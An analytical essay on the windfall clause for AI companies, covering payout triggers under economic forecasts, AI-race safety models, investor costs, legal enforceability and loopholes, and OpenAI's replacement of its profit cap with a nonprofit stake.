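Anthropic's own forecasts illustrate how much this could matter. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy to 2030, with AI taking over a growing share of office work and displaced workers looking for jobs in other occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the "substantial" scenario, AI makes the economy 8.3% larger than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment is 4.6%. That rate is not unusual, so it would not set off the unemployment trigger. But labour's share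 of income falls from 60% to 56.1%, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and office workers' pay hardly grows. Owners of capital receive about nine-tenths of the roughly $2.8 trillion in extra yearly income.

The "extreme" scenario makes the economy 32% larger and cuts the labour share to 45.2%. Those figures imply that workers as a group receive about $20 trillion a year with or without AI, so almost all of the gain, nearly $11 trillion, goes to owners. Office workers' pay falls by more than 10%. Yet unemployment is a little under 12%, which is above the 1982 peak but well below the peaks of 2020 and 1933. The economy would probably still be in Tier 2, which extends unemployment insurance but includes none of the new taxes or ways of sharing ownership.

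The windfall clause might not do much better here. Not all income from capital is company profit, but suppose that it were, and that ten signatories split the extra $11 trillion equally. Each would earn about 0.85% of 2026 world output, and together they would owe less than $100 billion, under 1% of the gain. If one signatory earned all $11 trillion, it would owe almost $2 trillion.

Korinek and colleagues left government policy, business cycles and the possibility of highly capable robots out of their model. Some economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the mildest one understated what the data already show. The model is still useful for checking a trigger because it describes how most of the gains could go to owners while unemployment looks ordinary. Many Americans expect something similar. In Anthropic's August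 2026 survey of about 11,000 of them, the typical answers implied an economy 10% larger by 2030 and unemployment of about 5%.

### Choosing a better trigger

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) analyses scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater income inequality, job losses and a higher capital share in different ways. This seems the right approach, since each can happen without the others, so a trigger tied to one will miss some cases of the others.

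The labour share is the obvious number to add, because it fell noticeably in both of Anthropic's more dramatic scenarios, but it is measured in different ways. Anthropic's model starts from about 60%, while the two US measures now at record lows stand at 53.0% and 49.6%. A rule that released money when the share fell below 55% would already have taken effect under both US measures but would be some way off under Anthropic's. A rule based on the fall from a fixed starting year would avoid part of this problem, but the US share began falling long before generative AI, so some of the payments would have little to do with AI. That would matter to an AI company asked to provide the money, though it may not matter much to the people who receive it.

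In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes long-term income support, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour on a large scale. A permanent fall in demand is closer to the actual worry than any unemployment rate, but nobody could confirm that it was permanent until years after it began. Acting on a wrong guess could also do harm. Anthropic's framework warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could make things worse when the jobs are not coming back, if those measures strengthen the link between having a job and having an income.

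A windfall clause could instead keep its profit trigger and lower the thresholds. If every threshold were a tenth as high, the 20% rate would start at 0.1% of world output and the 50% rate at 1%. The ten companies earning 0.5% each would then together owe 0.809% of world output, the same as a single company earning 5% owes under the original schedule. Under the lower thresholds, that single company would owe about 2.2% of world output, or 44% of its profits.

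The drawback is that payments would start now. Nvidia would owe about $30 billion on this year's expected operating income, instead of $1.4 billion. Few boards would volunteer for that, and directors could no longer argue that they may legally sign because a windfall is unlikely. The high thresholds make the promise cheap to give, but they also mean it would apply in very few futures.

Signatories could also add their profits together. In the ten-company future, the original schedule would apply to their combined profits, equal to 5% of world output, and they would divide the resulting $1.04 trillion payment in proportion to their profits. Each would pay about $104 billion instead of $5 billion on profits of $640 billion. Adding profits would avoid the double counting that adding sales would cause, because a developer's spending on chips reduces its own profit. A break-up would also no longer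 cancel the payments, provided that the new companies remained bound.

But each company's bill would then depend on its rivals' profits. A small signatory earning $64 billion would owe nothing on its own, but it would owe about $10 billion if the combined profits came to 5% of world output. Each company would be better off outside the pool while the others stayed in. Someone would also have to decide which chipmakers, cloud providers and software companies belonged to the AI industry. O'Keefe and colleagues note that cooperation among competitors can attract antitrust scrutiny, although the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, accepts that joint social-responsibility schemes can be useful without harming competition. A tax could pool profits more easily, since companies can't opt out.

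A fund could also collect and pay out money in different years and for different reasons. High profits are a reasonable sign of who can pay, but job losses and falling wages are better signs of who needs help. The fund could collect from companies at fairly low profit thresholds and pay out more when employment or wages fell. It would then have money to spend if jobs were lost in a year when no company made unusually high profits. It still couldn't help much if competition had kept profits low all along by passing the gains to customers. The money would then have to come from ordinary taxes.

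## Why a company would sign, and what signing does to competition

A windfall clause binds only the companies that agree to it, so they need a reason to sign. In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a signatory would gain public goodwill, recruit more easily, and run less risk of a government seizing its profits. These benefits would start at signing, while the payments would come much later, if ever.

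To show how little the promise might cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year indefinitely. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the cost of signing in 2019 at $649 million. That looked cheap next to existing corporate giving. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in cash that year alone, whereas the $649 million covers the whole promise.

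Signing looks much more expensive if the windfall is close. If the payments started after 5 years instead of 41, signing would cost about $29 billion at the same 1% chance of a windfall, and about $144 billion at a 5% chance. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign early. For a company with a clear prospect of a windfall, the benefits of signing would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

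### How good the evidence on motives is

To support the idea that signing could earn goodwill, O'Keefe and colleagues cite reviews that found a positive correlation between companies' social responsibility and their financial results. They describe a virtuous cycle in which good deeds improve a company's reputation and the resulting profits pay for more good deeds. But that means some of the correlation comes from profitable companies having more to give away. They also cite the scholar David Vogel, who thought responsibility made business sense only for firms that build their identity on it and firms with visible brands that activists might target. The big AI companies probably belong in the second group. Columbia Business School mentions a 2015 study in which 66% of consumers said they would pay more for products from morally upstanding firms, but people can say this without spending anything.

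The argument that signing would help a company recruit has more specific support. In 2018 Google withdrew from bidding on a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and a group of technology workers credited pressure from staff. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a Norwegian study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid employees 38% less than firms with a poor one. If AI researchers accepted a similar discount, the savings on salaries could cover the cost of a clause.

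That seems unlikely. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, reviews the Norwegian study, which she co-wrote. It covered more than 100,000 full-time employees, and almost all of the effect came from men. For women the difference was small or absent, possibly because the job categories were too coarse. Nyborg also warns that lower wages don't necessarily make responsible firms more profitable, because being responsible costs money. And the study compares general reputations, so it doesn't show how one additional promise would affect pay.

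Experiments can isolate the effect of a donation better. *Who Benefits from Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Slonim 2021) used a laboratory game in which employers offer wages and workers decide how much effort to give in return. Earlier versions had found that corporate donations made people work harder. Once the design accounted for workers choosing their employer, donations mattered less than they had seemed to, and wages were still the best way to attract and motivate workers. Employers who donated also offered lower wages, so workers in effect paid for the donations and profits stayed the same.

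Research by Vanessa Burbano, as described by Columbia Business School, is more encouraging. Workers asked for less pay from firms that prominently signalled social responsibility, and the top performers were the most willing to give up pay. So a clause may well help a company hire some of the people it most wants. But AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so a promise that lowers the value of those shares also cuts their pay.

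The evidence on expropriation is the thinnest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a government would hesitate to seize a company that had promised its citizens money, and that other countries would object if it did. Most of their sources are legal articles about industries such as mining and oil, where companies spend on local communities to keep their consent. These articles show that companies believe such spending protects them, but not how often it has stopped a seizure.

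O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing a windfall clause might suggest to politicians that a company expects to become enormous, and make it a target for nationalisation. One of their report's historical examples shows a similar problem. Union Minière, a company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. Worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in 1946, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

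### A race in which safety costs time

A company might also sign because the clause could make its rivals less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied this by adding such a clause to an older model of an AI race.

The older model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, meaning how quickly it could get there without precautions, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.4 means a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster.

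Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A team with higher enmity will sacrifice more safety to avoid losing.

Bova and colleagues added two quantities. The pledged share, p here, is the fraction of the prize that the winner must donate. Donation enmity, d, is how bad a company considers the donations, again compared with a disaster. If d is 0, the company values the donated money as highly as its own profits. If d is 1, the money might as well have gone up in smoke. With s for the winner's safety, the expected payoffs are:

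- Winner: s × [(1 − p) + p(1 − d)]
- Loser: s × [(1 − p)(1 − e) + p(1 − d)]

The donated part, p(1 − d), is the same in both lines because a company values the donations equally whoever makes them. The difference between winning and losing is therefore s × (1 − p) × e. Pledging half the prize halves that difference, so a company has less to gain by cutting corners to come first.

### Two companies

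Suppose company A has a capability of 1.2 and company B has 1.0, and both know this. Enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2.

Without a clause, A chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.8. To match that score, B would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting A win is also worth 0.2 to B (a 40% chance of success times 0.5), so B has no reason to overtake. If A were any more careful, B would gain by overtaking. A therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

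If half the prize is pledged, losing is less bad for B, so A can raise its safety to 0.72 before B is tempted to overtake it. The table gives the results for other pledges.

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 18% | 53% | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | About 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
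| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A does best by pledging about 65%, the smallest share that lets it take every precaution. Pledging more would give away more of the prize without adding any safety.

The 18% row shows roughly the share that a company earning 10% of world output would pay under the schedule in the 2020 report. A pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to 53%. Bova and colleagues get their striking results from much larger pledges, often of the entire prize.

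The result also depends on companies not strongly disliking the donations. If donation enmity were 0.9, A would have to pledge 94% of the prize to reach full safety, and its payoff would drop from 0.40 to 0.16, so A would do better to refuse to sign and accept the risk.

### When signing pays in the model

Bova and colleagues first considered companies that sign before anyone knows who is ahead, and found that joining makes them better off in many settings. Their main example has two companies with an enmity of 0.5, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. Without a clause, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of about 23% and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each company. If both pledge the entire prize, neither has any reason to race, so both take full precautions and each gets 1 − d whoever wins, where d is donation enmity. Signing therefore makes both better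 off as long as d is below about 0.4.

Bova and colleagues also found that signing becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind, and the average chance of disaster rises to 45%. Companies then benefit from signing up to a donation enmity of about 0.67. This is higher than the enmity between the companies, so a company could prefer a rival's victory to the donations and still be better off signing. Stronger enmity between the companies has a similar effect, as does a technology for which skipping precautions saves more time. They advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get companies to sign, since the negotiations might fail.

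Information can increase the danger too. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. In the two-company example, companies without this information would take every precaution, whereas the chance of disaster is 23% when everyone's capability is public. Companies that sign a clause early may no longer want it once they learn who is ahead.

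Bova and colleagues' third finding is that companies rarely want to withdraw. This is right for a company that is behind, and for a leader in a close race. In the table, A gets 0.80 with everything pledged and 0.40 with no clause. But a leader with a big enough lead can take full precautions without the clause, so the clause costs it money and doesn't make it safer. Bova and colleagues include this case, but their conclusion understates how common it is. In their two-company example, with everything pledged and a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would be better off without the clause 64% of the time, compared with about 33% with five companies.

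The company most likely to owe the money is therefore the one most likely to want to leave the pact. Whether it can leave depends on the law, but the model assumes that signatories keep their promise.

### What the model assumes

The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. Under this arrangement, which economists call an assurance contract, nobody gives up part of the prize while a rival keeps all of it. But a single company or government laboratory can then block the clause for everyone by refusing to sign. The clause in the 2020 report has no such condition, and Bova and colleagues didn't test what happens when only some companies sign.

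They also assume that a disaster would ruin every company equally and that no company can earn a windfall without risking such a disaster. Executives lose the main reason to sign if they believe they can make enormous profits with ordinary products, or that a disaster would mainly hurt other people. Whether they hold these beliefs affects the result more than the exact size of the pledge does.

The model by Bova and colleagues also assumes that one winner takes the whole prize, which describes a race to a single breakthrough better than it describes several companies selling similar systems. The prize can include power as well as money, and the model lets companies share all of it, whereas a windfall clause shares only profits. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause doesn't distribute control of the technology, so it would do little to slow a company that is racing for control.

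### Who gets to spend the money

The payoff formulas assume that a company values donations equally, no matter which company makes them. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argues that this wouldn't be true in practice, because the winning company's chief executive would end up choosing where the money goes.

Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that makes $1 trillion in profit. Without a clause, the founder's share is $100 billion. If a clause makes the company donate half its profit, that share drops to $50 billion, but the founder may also direct $500 billion in donations. The founder can't spend the donations on personal luxuries, but many very rich people care about political causes, and "the benefit of humanity" is vague enough to cover most of them. Larks thinks such a founder might prefer the clause and have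 even more reason to beat competitors.

The 50% figure is an extreme case. Under the 2020 schedule, a company earning 10% of world output would donate about 18% of its profits. The founder would then own about 8% of the profits and direct another 18%, and so would still influence more than twice as much money as before.

Rival executives would also have more reason to race. Larks points out that shares already spread profits to some extent, because pension funds and index funds own a slice of every large company, including the winner. An executive who loses the race probably owns some of that stock through such a fund. A clause takes money from the winner's shareholders and, in Larks's account, gives control of it to a competitor, possibly one with opposite politics.

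As a rough illustration, suppose that in the two-company example half the prize is pledged and the winner values donations it controls as much as profits. If the loser minds those donations as much as it would mind the winner keeping the money, the chance of disaster stays at 60%, the same as without the clause. If the loser minds them more, with a donation enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster rises to 69%.

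Wide ownership of shares does less to address inequality than to discourage racing. More than half of Americans have some money in the stock market, but the amounts are very unequal. In the comments on the post, Misha Yagudin also doubted that directors chosen by index funds would represent ordinary people. Larks was more concerned with the race, which depends on whether rival executives and investors own shares in each other's companies. Many of them may, but owning an index fund would do little to reassure a founder whose fortune is mostly in one company.

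The most important reply came from another commenter, Ben West, who pointed out that the chief executive wouldn't spend the money, because the distribution schemes sketched in the 2020 report all send it to a body that the company doesn't control. In one scheme, a fund would recruit managers from several countries, require at least two managers to approve each grant, and bar them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. In another, a trust would treat everyone alive as an equal beneficiary.

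Larks answered that the post was about how companies would probably carry out a clause in practice. As of March 2023, Larks knew of no company that had signed one and set up a legally binding trust, and expected managers to have a lot of say over any trust they created. Oversight by the company's board would prevent the worst abuses but leave the chief executive plenty of discretion, since many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or fill their boards with friends.

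West is right about the proposal, and Larks's worry about what companies would do is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues even suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. That would make signing more attractive to executives, but the clause would then do less to discourage racing. A contract could avoid this by naming the beneficiaries before anyone has won, and Larks says the incentive to race would fall considerably if every company named the same ones. Equal cash payments to everyone would leave the winner very little to control, though they would be hard to organise.

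West also asked whether shareholders could direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would reduce the incentive to race but thought it would remove most of the clause's effect, because shareholders who already give to charity could replace their own donations with the company's.

### What investors would pay

The company's owners give up the money even if an independent body spends it. Investors might therefore prefer companies that haven't signed, which would make a responsible company less likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that paying in shares and issuing preferred shares to new investors would prevent this.

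However, the price of a share depends on the payments investors expect from it, adjusted for how likely and how distant they are. A clause reduces those payments in some futures, and the reduction is the same whether the company owes cash or shares. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, while one that owes $1 billion in shares can issue them to the nonprofit and spend $1 billion buying back others. Either way, the existing owners are $1 billion worse off.

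Giving new investors preferred shares, which are paid first, doesn't remove the cost either. Being paid first helps most when a company can't pay everyone, but the company owes money under the clause only when it is extremely rich. To protect new investors then, the contract would have to exempt their shares from the clause. The existing owners would then bear the whole cost, or the beneficiaries would receive less.

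Exempting new shares would also let a company escape the clause. If a start-up with 100 shares bound by the clause sold 300 exempt shares as it grew, the clause would apply to only a quarter of its profits. It could then sell more exempt shares and use the money to buy back the original 100, until the clause applied to almost none of its profits. Giving the nonprofit its own shares on the day of signing would make this harder, but investors would factor those shares into the price from the start.

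This matters more the closer the company is to a windfall. For a company that investors would otherwise value at $500 billion, an expected cost of $649 million lowers the share price by about 0.1%, which is too little to notice. A 1% chance of payments starting in five years has an expected cost of $29 billion, which lowers the share price by about 6%, so the company would have to sell about 6% more shares to raise the same money. That is a real handicap in a race that depends on buying computing power, though perhaps not a decisive one.

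A clause could also discourage investment in projects that pay off only in the best futures. Because the 2020 schedule ignores tax, a US company in the top bracket would owe 50 cents of each extra dollar under the clause and about 21 cents in federal tax, leaving 29 cents. If a government responded to the windfall by raising the tax rate above 50%, the company would lose money on every extra dollar it earned. Larks suggests avoiding this by defining profit after tax, which would also reduce what the clause collects.

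Investors would also price in the benefits of signing. If a clause helped a company hire better researchers or stay on good terms with governments, its shares would be worth more, and the gain could exceed the cost of the clause. The evidence for those benefits is too weak for a company that expects a windfall soon to rely on such a gain, but even a modest benefit could be enough for a company that thinks a windfall is remote.

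## Whether a promise made early can be enforced later

A windfall clause is useless if the company can avoid paying. Shareholders might argue that the directors had no right to promise the money, and later managers might look for a way to break the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues considered both risks, mostly under the law of Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are incorporated.

### Whether directors may sign

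Delaware companies may give to charity, but their directors must act in the company's interests when approving gifts. Courts usually apply the business judgment rule, under which a judge doesn't second-guess directors who had no personal stake in a decision and took reasonable care over it. The benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues found that no modern American court had struck down a corporate gift.

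Delaware courts also require gifts to be "reasonable", and use the limit on tax deductions for such gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. The only Delaware case on this point is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, about a company's gifts to a museum. One side valued the gifts at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court accepted them as reasonable without deciding which figure was right, and the state's supreme court agreed. The case is fairly thin support because the court was approving a settlement, not ruling on the gifts after a trial.

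A signatory earning 10% of world output would owe about 18% of its profits, so the clause might fail this test if a court applied the test in the year of payment. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the court should instead consider the expected cost on the day of signing. They estimate that cost at $649 million, which is low because the payments are unlikely and distant. At their discount rate, a dollar owed in 41 years is worth about 1.3 cents today.

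They compare the clause to stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook granted options to Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at about $100 million, and by 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but the options were probably a reasonable bet when the board granted them.

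O'Keefe and colleagues call such options "incontrovertibly permissible", which is too strong. In 2018 Tesla granted Elon Musk options in 12 blocks, each covering 1% of its shares, which he could earn by meeting targets for the company's market value and operations. The grant was worth $2.6 billion on paper when it was made and could have reached $55.8 billion. A shareholder sued, and in 2024 McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, cancelled the options. The state's supreme court reversed that ruling in December 2025 (Morris James, 2026).

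McCormick didn't apply the business judgment rule because she found that Musk had controlled the negotiations over his own pay. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that Delaware courts review a decision more strictly when the directors have a conflict of interest. A promise to an independent charity should avoid this problem. But if a founder expected to direct the donations, as Larks fears, shareholders would have a better case. O'Keefe and colleagues think a manager would lose the rule's protection by giving company money to a nonprofit that also employs them, although courts have let executives support their favourite charities.

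More fundamentally, the argument from expected cost works only while a windfall is unlikely. Under the 10% guide, a company with a taxable income of $272 billion, roughly Nvidia's expected operating income this year, could give about $27 billion. A clause with a 1% chance of payments starting in five years has an expected cost of $29 billion, which is close to that amount. At a 5% chance, the expected cost is $144 billion, more than five times what the guide would allow. An AI developer that is still losing money has no taxable income, so the guide would allow it no gifts at all.

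The guide isn't a strict limit, and a court might compare the cost with many years of income instead of one. Directors could also argue that the benefits of signing outweigh the cost, though the evidence for those benefits is weak. Public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have more freedom because their directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Still, the promise would be hardest to justify at the companies most likely to owe money under it.

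### Who could sue, and when

A shareholder who objected to the clause would normally have to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. These suits rarely proceed far, because the shareholder must either ask the board to bring the case or show that the board is too conflicted to consider it fairly. According to Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation*, boards almost never agree to sue, and courts treat a shareholder who asks as having conceded that the board is impartial.

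Delaware courts also usually give shareholders only three years from signing to bring such claims, which is one of the best reasons to sign early. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year contract to charter ships that the company had signed in 1986. They argued that the wrong continued for as long as the company carried out the contract, but the court held that any wrong had happened at signing. If a company signed a windfall clause in 2027, its shareholders would probably have until 2030 to sue, even if the first large payment came in 2045.

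O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a Delaware court would block payments to a charity that had done nothing wrong, even if a shareholder had a good case. When shareholders challenged the sale of El Paso, an energy company, the judge thought they would probably win at trial but refused to rewrite the merger agreement because that would have been unfair to the buyer. In the *Revlon* takeover case, a court overrode a bidder's contract, but that bidder had helped shut out a rival. A court might see a charity run by the company's own managers as more like the bidder in *Revlon* than the buyer of El Paso.

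The charity also needs to be able to sue the company. Larks doubts that "all humanity" could bring a class action, so the contract should name a specific organisation. Courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, but American courts make an exception for promises to charities. California and New York also require that someone acted because of the promise, which the charity could show by hiring staff and preparing to distribute the money. Under English law, which is stricter, the charity would have to give something in return, or the company would have to make the promise in a formal deed.

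Someone must then make sure the charity does its job. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have little incentive to do so, and suggest that the charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor and sue it.

### What a court could order

If a company has earned a windfall and refuses to pay, the charity's case is fairly simple because the accounts show how much the company owes. A breach before the profits arrive is much harder to remedy. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, which Bridge wrote as a law student, examines this question under English law.

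English courts award damages only for losses that both parties could see were "not unlikely" when they signed. Judges can value a lost chance of receiving money, but they ignore chances that are no more than "remote speculation". The charity would have to persuade a judge that the company had been on its way to earning more than 1% of world output, while the company would deny it and hold most of the evidence.

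This conflicts with the argument that allowed the directors to sign. The company told its shareholders that the clause was cheap because a windfall was very unlikely. The charity must argue that the windfall was likely enough to deserve compensation, and the company can quote its own earlier statements against that claim. A probability of a few per cent might satisfy both courts or neither.

With remedies this uncertain, a company could save money by breaking its promise, which economists call efficient breach. Suppose a developer expects to owe $268 billion next year and finds a way to break the contract now. If it sees a 40% chance that a court will award the full amount and expects to spend $5 billion on lawyers, breaking the contract would cost it about $112 billion on average, less than half of what it would otherwise owe. Bridge acknowledges that this kind of calculation leaves out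 the damage to the company's reputation and its managers' own wish to keep the promise.

A court can sometimes order a party to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English courts refuse if the order would force a company to break a contract with an innocent third party. They also seldom order it when damages would be enough, and a windfall clause is mostly a promise of money. Bridge therefore recommends promising a special class of shares, which the charity couldn't buy anywhere else.

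He also suggests that a panel of experts decide how much the charity has lost, though the company would want sceptics about AI on the panel. Both parties could also state in the contract that a windfall is *not* remote speculation, but Bridge thinks an English court would probably strike this out as a penalty, and directors would have trouble explaining it to shareholders who had been told the opposite.

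In a longer analysis, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge raises a smaller risk from competition law. If AI companies publicly encouraged one another to sign, a regulator might treat the clauses as coordination between competitors, declare them void and fine the companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. He considers this unlikely but advises signatories not to publicise the clause heavily. A company that followed his advice would miss much of the goodwill it hoped to gain by signing.

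### Ways out of the contract

A signatory might try to book its profits in another company in the same group. The schedule already counts the profits of subsidiaries, and O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company too. The signatory couldn't pay everything out as dividends either, because Delaware companies may pay dividends only from what is left after their debts.

A company that reincorporates in another country keeps its debts, so the contract would still bind it, but the move could make it harder for a court to reach its assets. A company can also put a new foreign parent above itself, as some American firms have done to reduce their taxes, and that parent would not have signed the contract. The contract should therefore name the courts and the law that apply, and forbid this kind of reorganisation unless the new parent signs too.

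Selling the technology would be harder to stop. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale wouldn't help the owners, because the price would count as profit and fall under the clause, but this assumes that the buyer pays full value. In Bridge's example, a large shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, and makes the company sell it to a firm that hasn't signed the clause. The company's shareholders receive shares in that firm in return.

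Suppose the division sells for $100 billion and the company has no other profit that year. The sale falls below the $128 billion threshold, so the company owes nothing. If the division later earns $2.56 trillion a year, the shareholders benefit through their new shares, while the charity loses $268 billion a year. To reverse the sale, the charity would have to prove that both firms had acted in bad faith. Bridge suggests requiring the company to notify the charity before it transfers valuable AI, so the charity can go to court first. A commenter on Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* pointed out that the company could also avoid paying by buying assets from its shareholders at inflated prices.

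The company could also ask to renegotiate. A charity facing ten years in court might reasonably take $20 billion now over a claim that could be worth far more. Renegotiation can also be justified. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Stable Agreements* gives the example of someone who rents a neon sign before a war, after which lighting restrictions make it useless. Advanced AI could similarly make a windfall clause unworkable, perhaps by making the usual measures of world output misleading. But a term that allows sensible changes also gives the company a way to press for a discount, so an independent body should have to approve any change.

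The AI safety researcher Jan Leike objected in 2020 that a signatory could outspend its opponents. If a company earned $11 trillion in a year, he wrote, it might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause might have $10 million, a millionth as much. He knew of no legal battle that uneven. When McDonald's sued two activists for libel over a leaflet, it reportedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000 or so, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1.

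Leike said his numbers were made up, and they overstate the problem. Under the 2020 schedule, a company earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that. The charity wouldn't be limited to the drafters' budget either. In Leike's other example, US states sued the tobacco companies and reached a $206 billion settlement. Their lawyers worked for incentive fees and received more than $8 billion. A charity with a good claim to $2 trillion could surely find lawyers on similar terms. O'Keefe also replied that the clause should name one or a few recipients and make the company pay their legal costs.

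Leike's argument about drafting is stronger. Lawyers hired in 2045 can argue over a contract from 2027, but they can't rewrite it to close a loophole. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some loopholes would probably remain. They also worry that a company with windfall profits could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the charity a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court, though no contract can do much if the courts stop working.

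### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a promise much like a windfall clause, but it didn't last. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and any profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Apart from that claim on excess profits, the nonprofit owned little of the business it controlled, about 2% according to press reports in 2023.

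In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating its nonprofit from the company, so that the nonprofit would run charitable projects and no longer control the company. Press reports the next month valued the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compares this plan with the final deal of 28 October 2025. Both removed the profit caps. But under the final deal the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some of its control and received 26% of the company, which *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that will give it an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

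Investors had been pressing for the change. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the restructuring had failed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), SoftBank had approved $22.5 billion in funding days earlier, on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring.

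Whether the public lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI hasn't published the details of the caps, so suppose they would have limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. The table compares the old arrangement with the new stake, ignoring the warrant and any shares OpenAI issues later.

| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
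|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the old arrangement unless total payments exceed the combined caps by about 35%, beyond which the old arrangement would have given it far more. OpenAI therefore replaced a promise that mattered only if it became enormously profitable with one that pays in a wider range of futures. Not For Private Gain considers the exchange a loss for the public unless the stake and warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up. The group also worries that the warrant's deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

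The nonprofit was supposed to protect the public's claim, but its directors were also responsible for the business. Even after the restructuring, the nonprofit's board and the company's board had the same members, with one exception. Outside pressure came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have gone to court. Nonprofit groups urged them to block the deal, but the two officials instead obtained 20 concessions. Fortune (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then agreed not to oppose it.

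The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation sole power to appoint the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not profit, when they decide on safety and security. A Foundation committee can stop the release of a model. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a San Francisco court will settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A windfall clause could copy several of these terms, but the memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to keep a minimum stake or spend money by any particular date.

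The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away very little of its wealth. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly one four-thousandth of its holdings.

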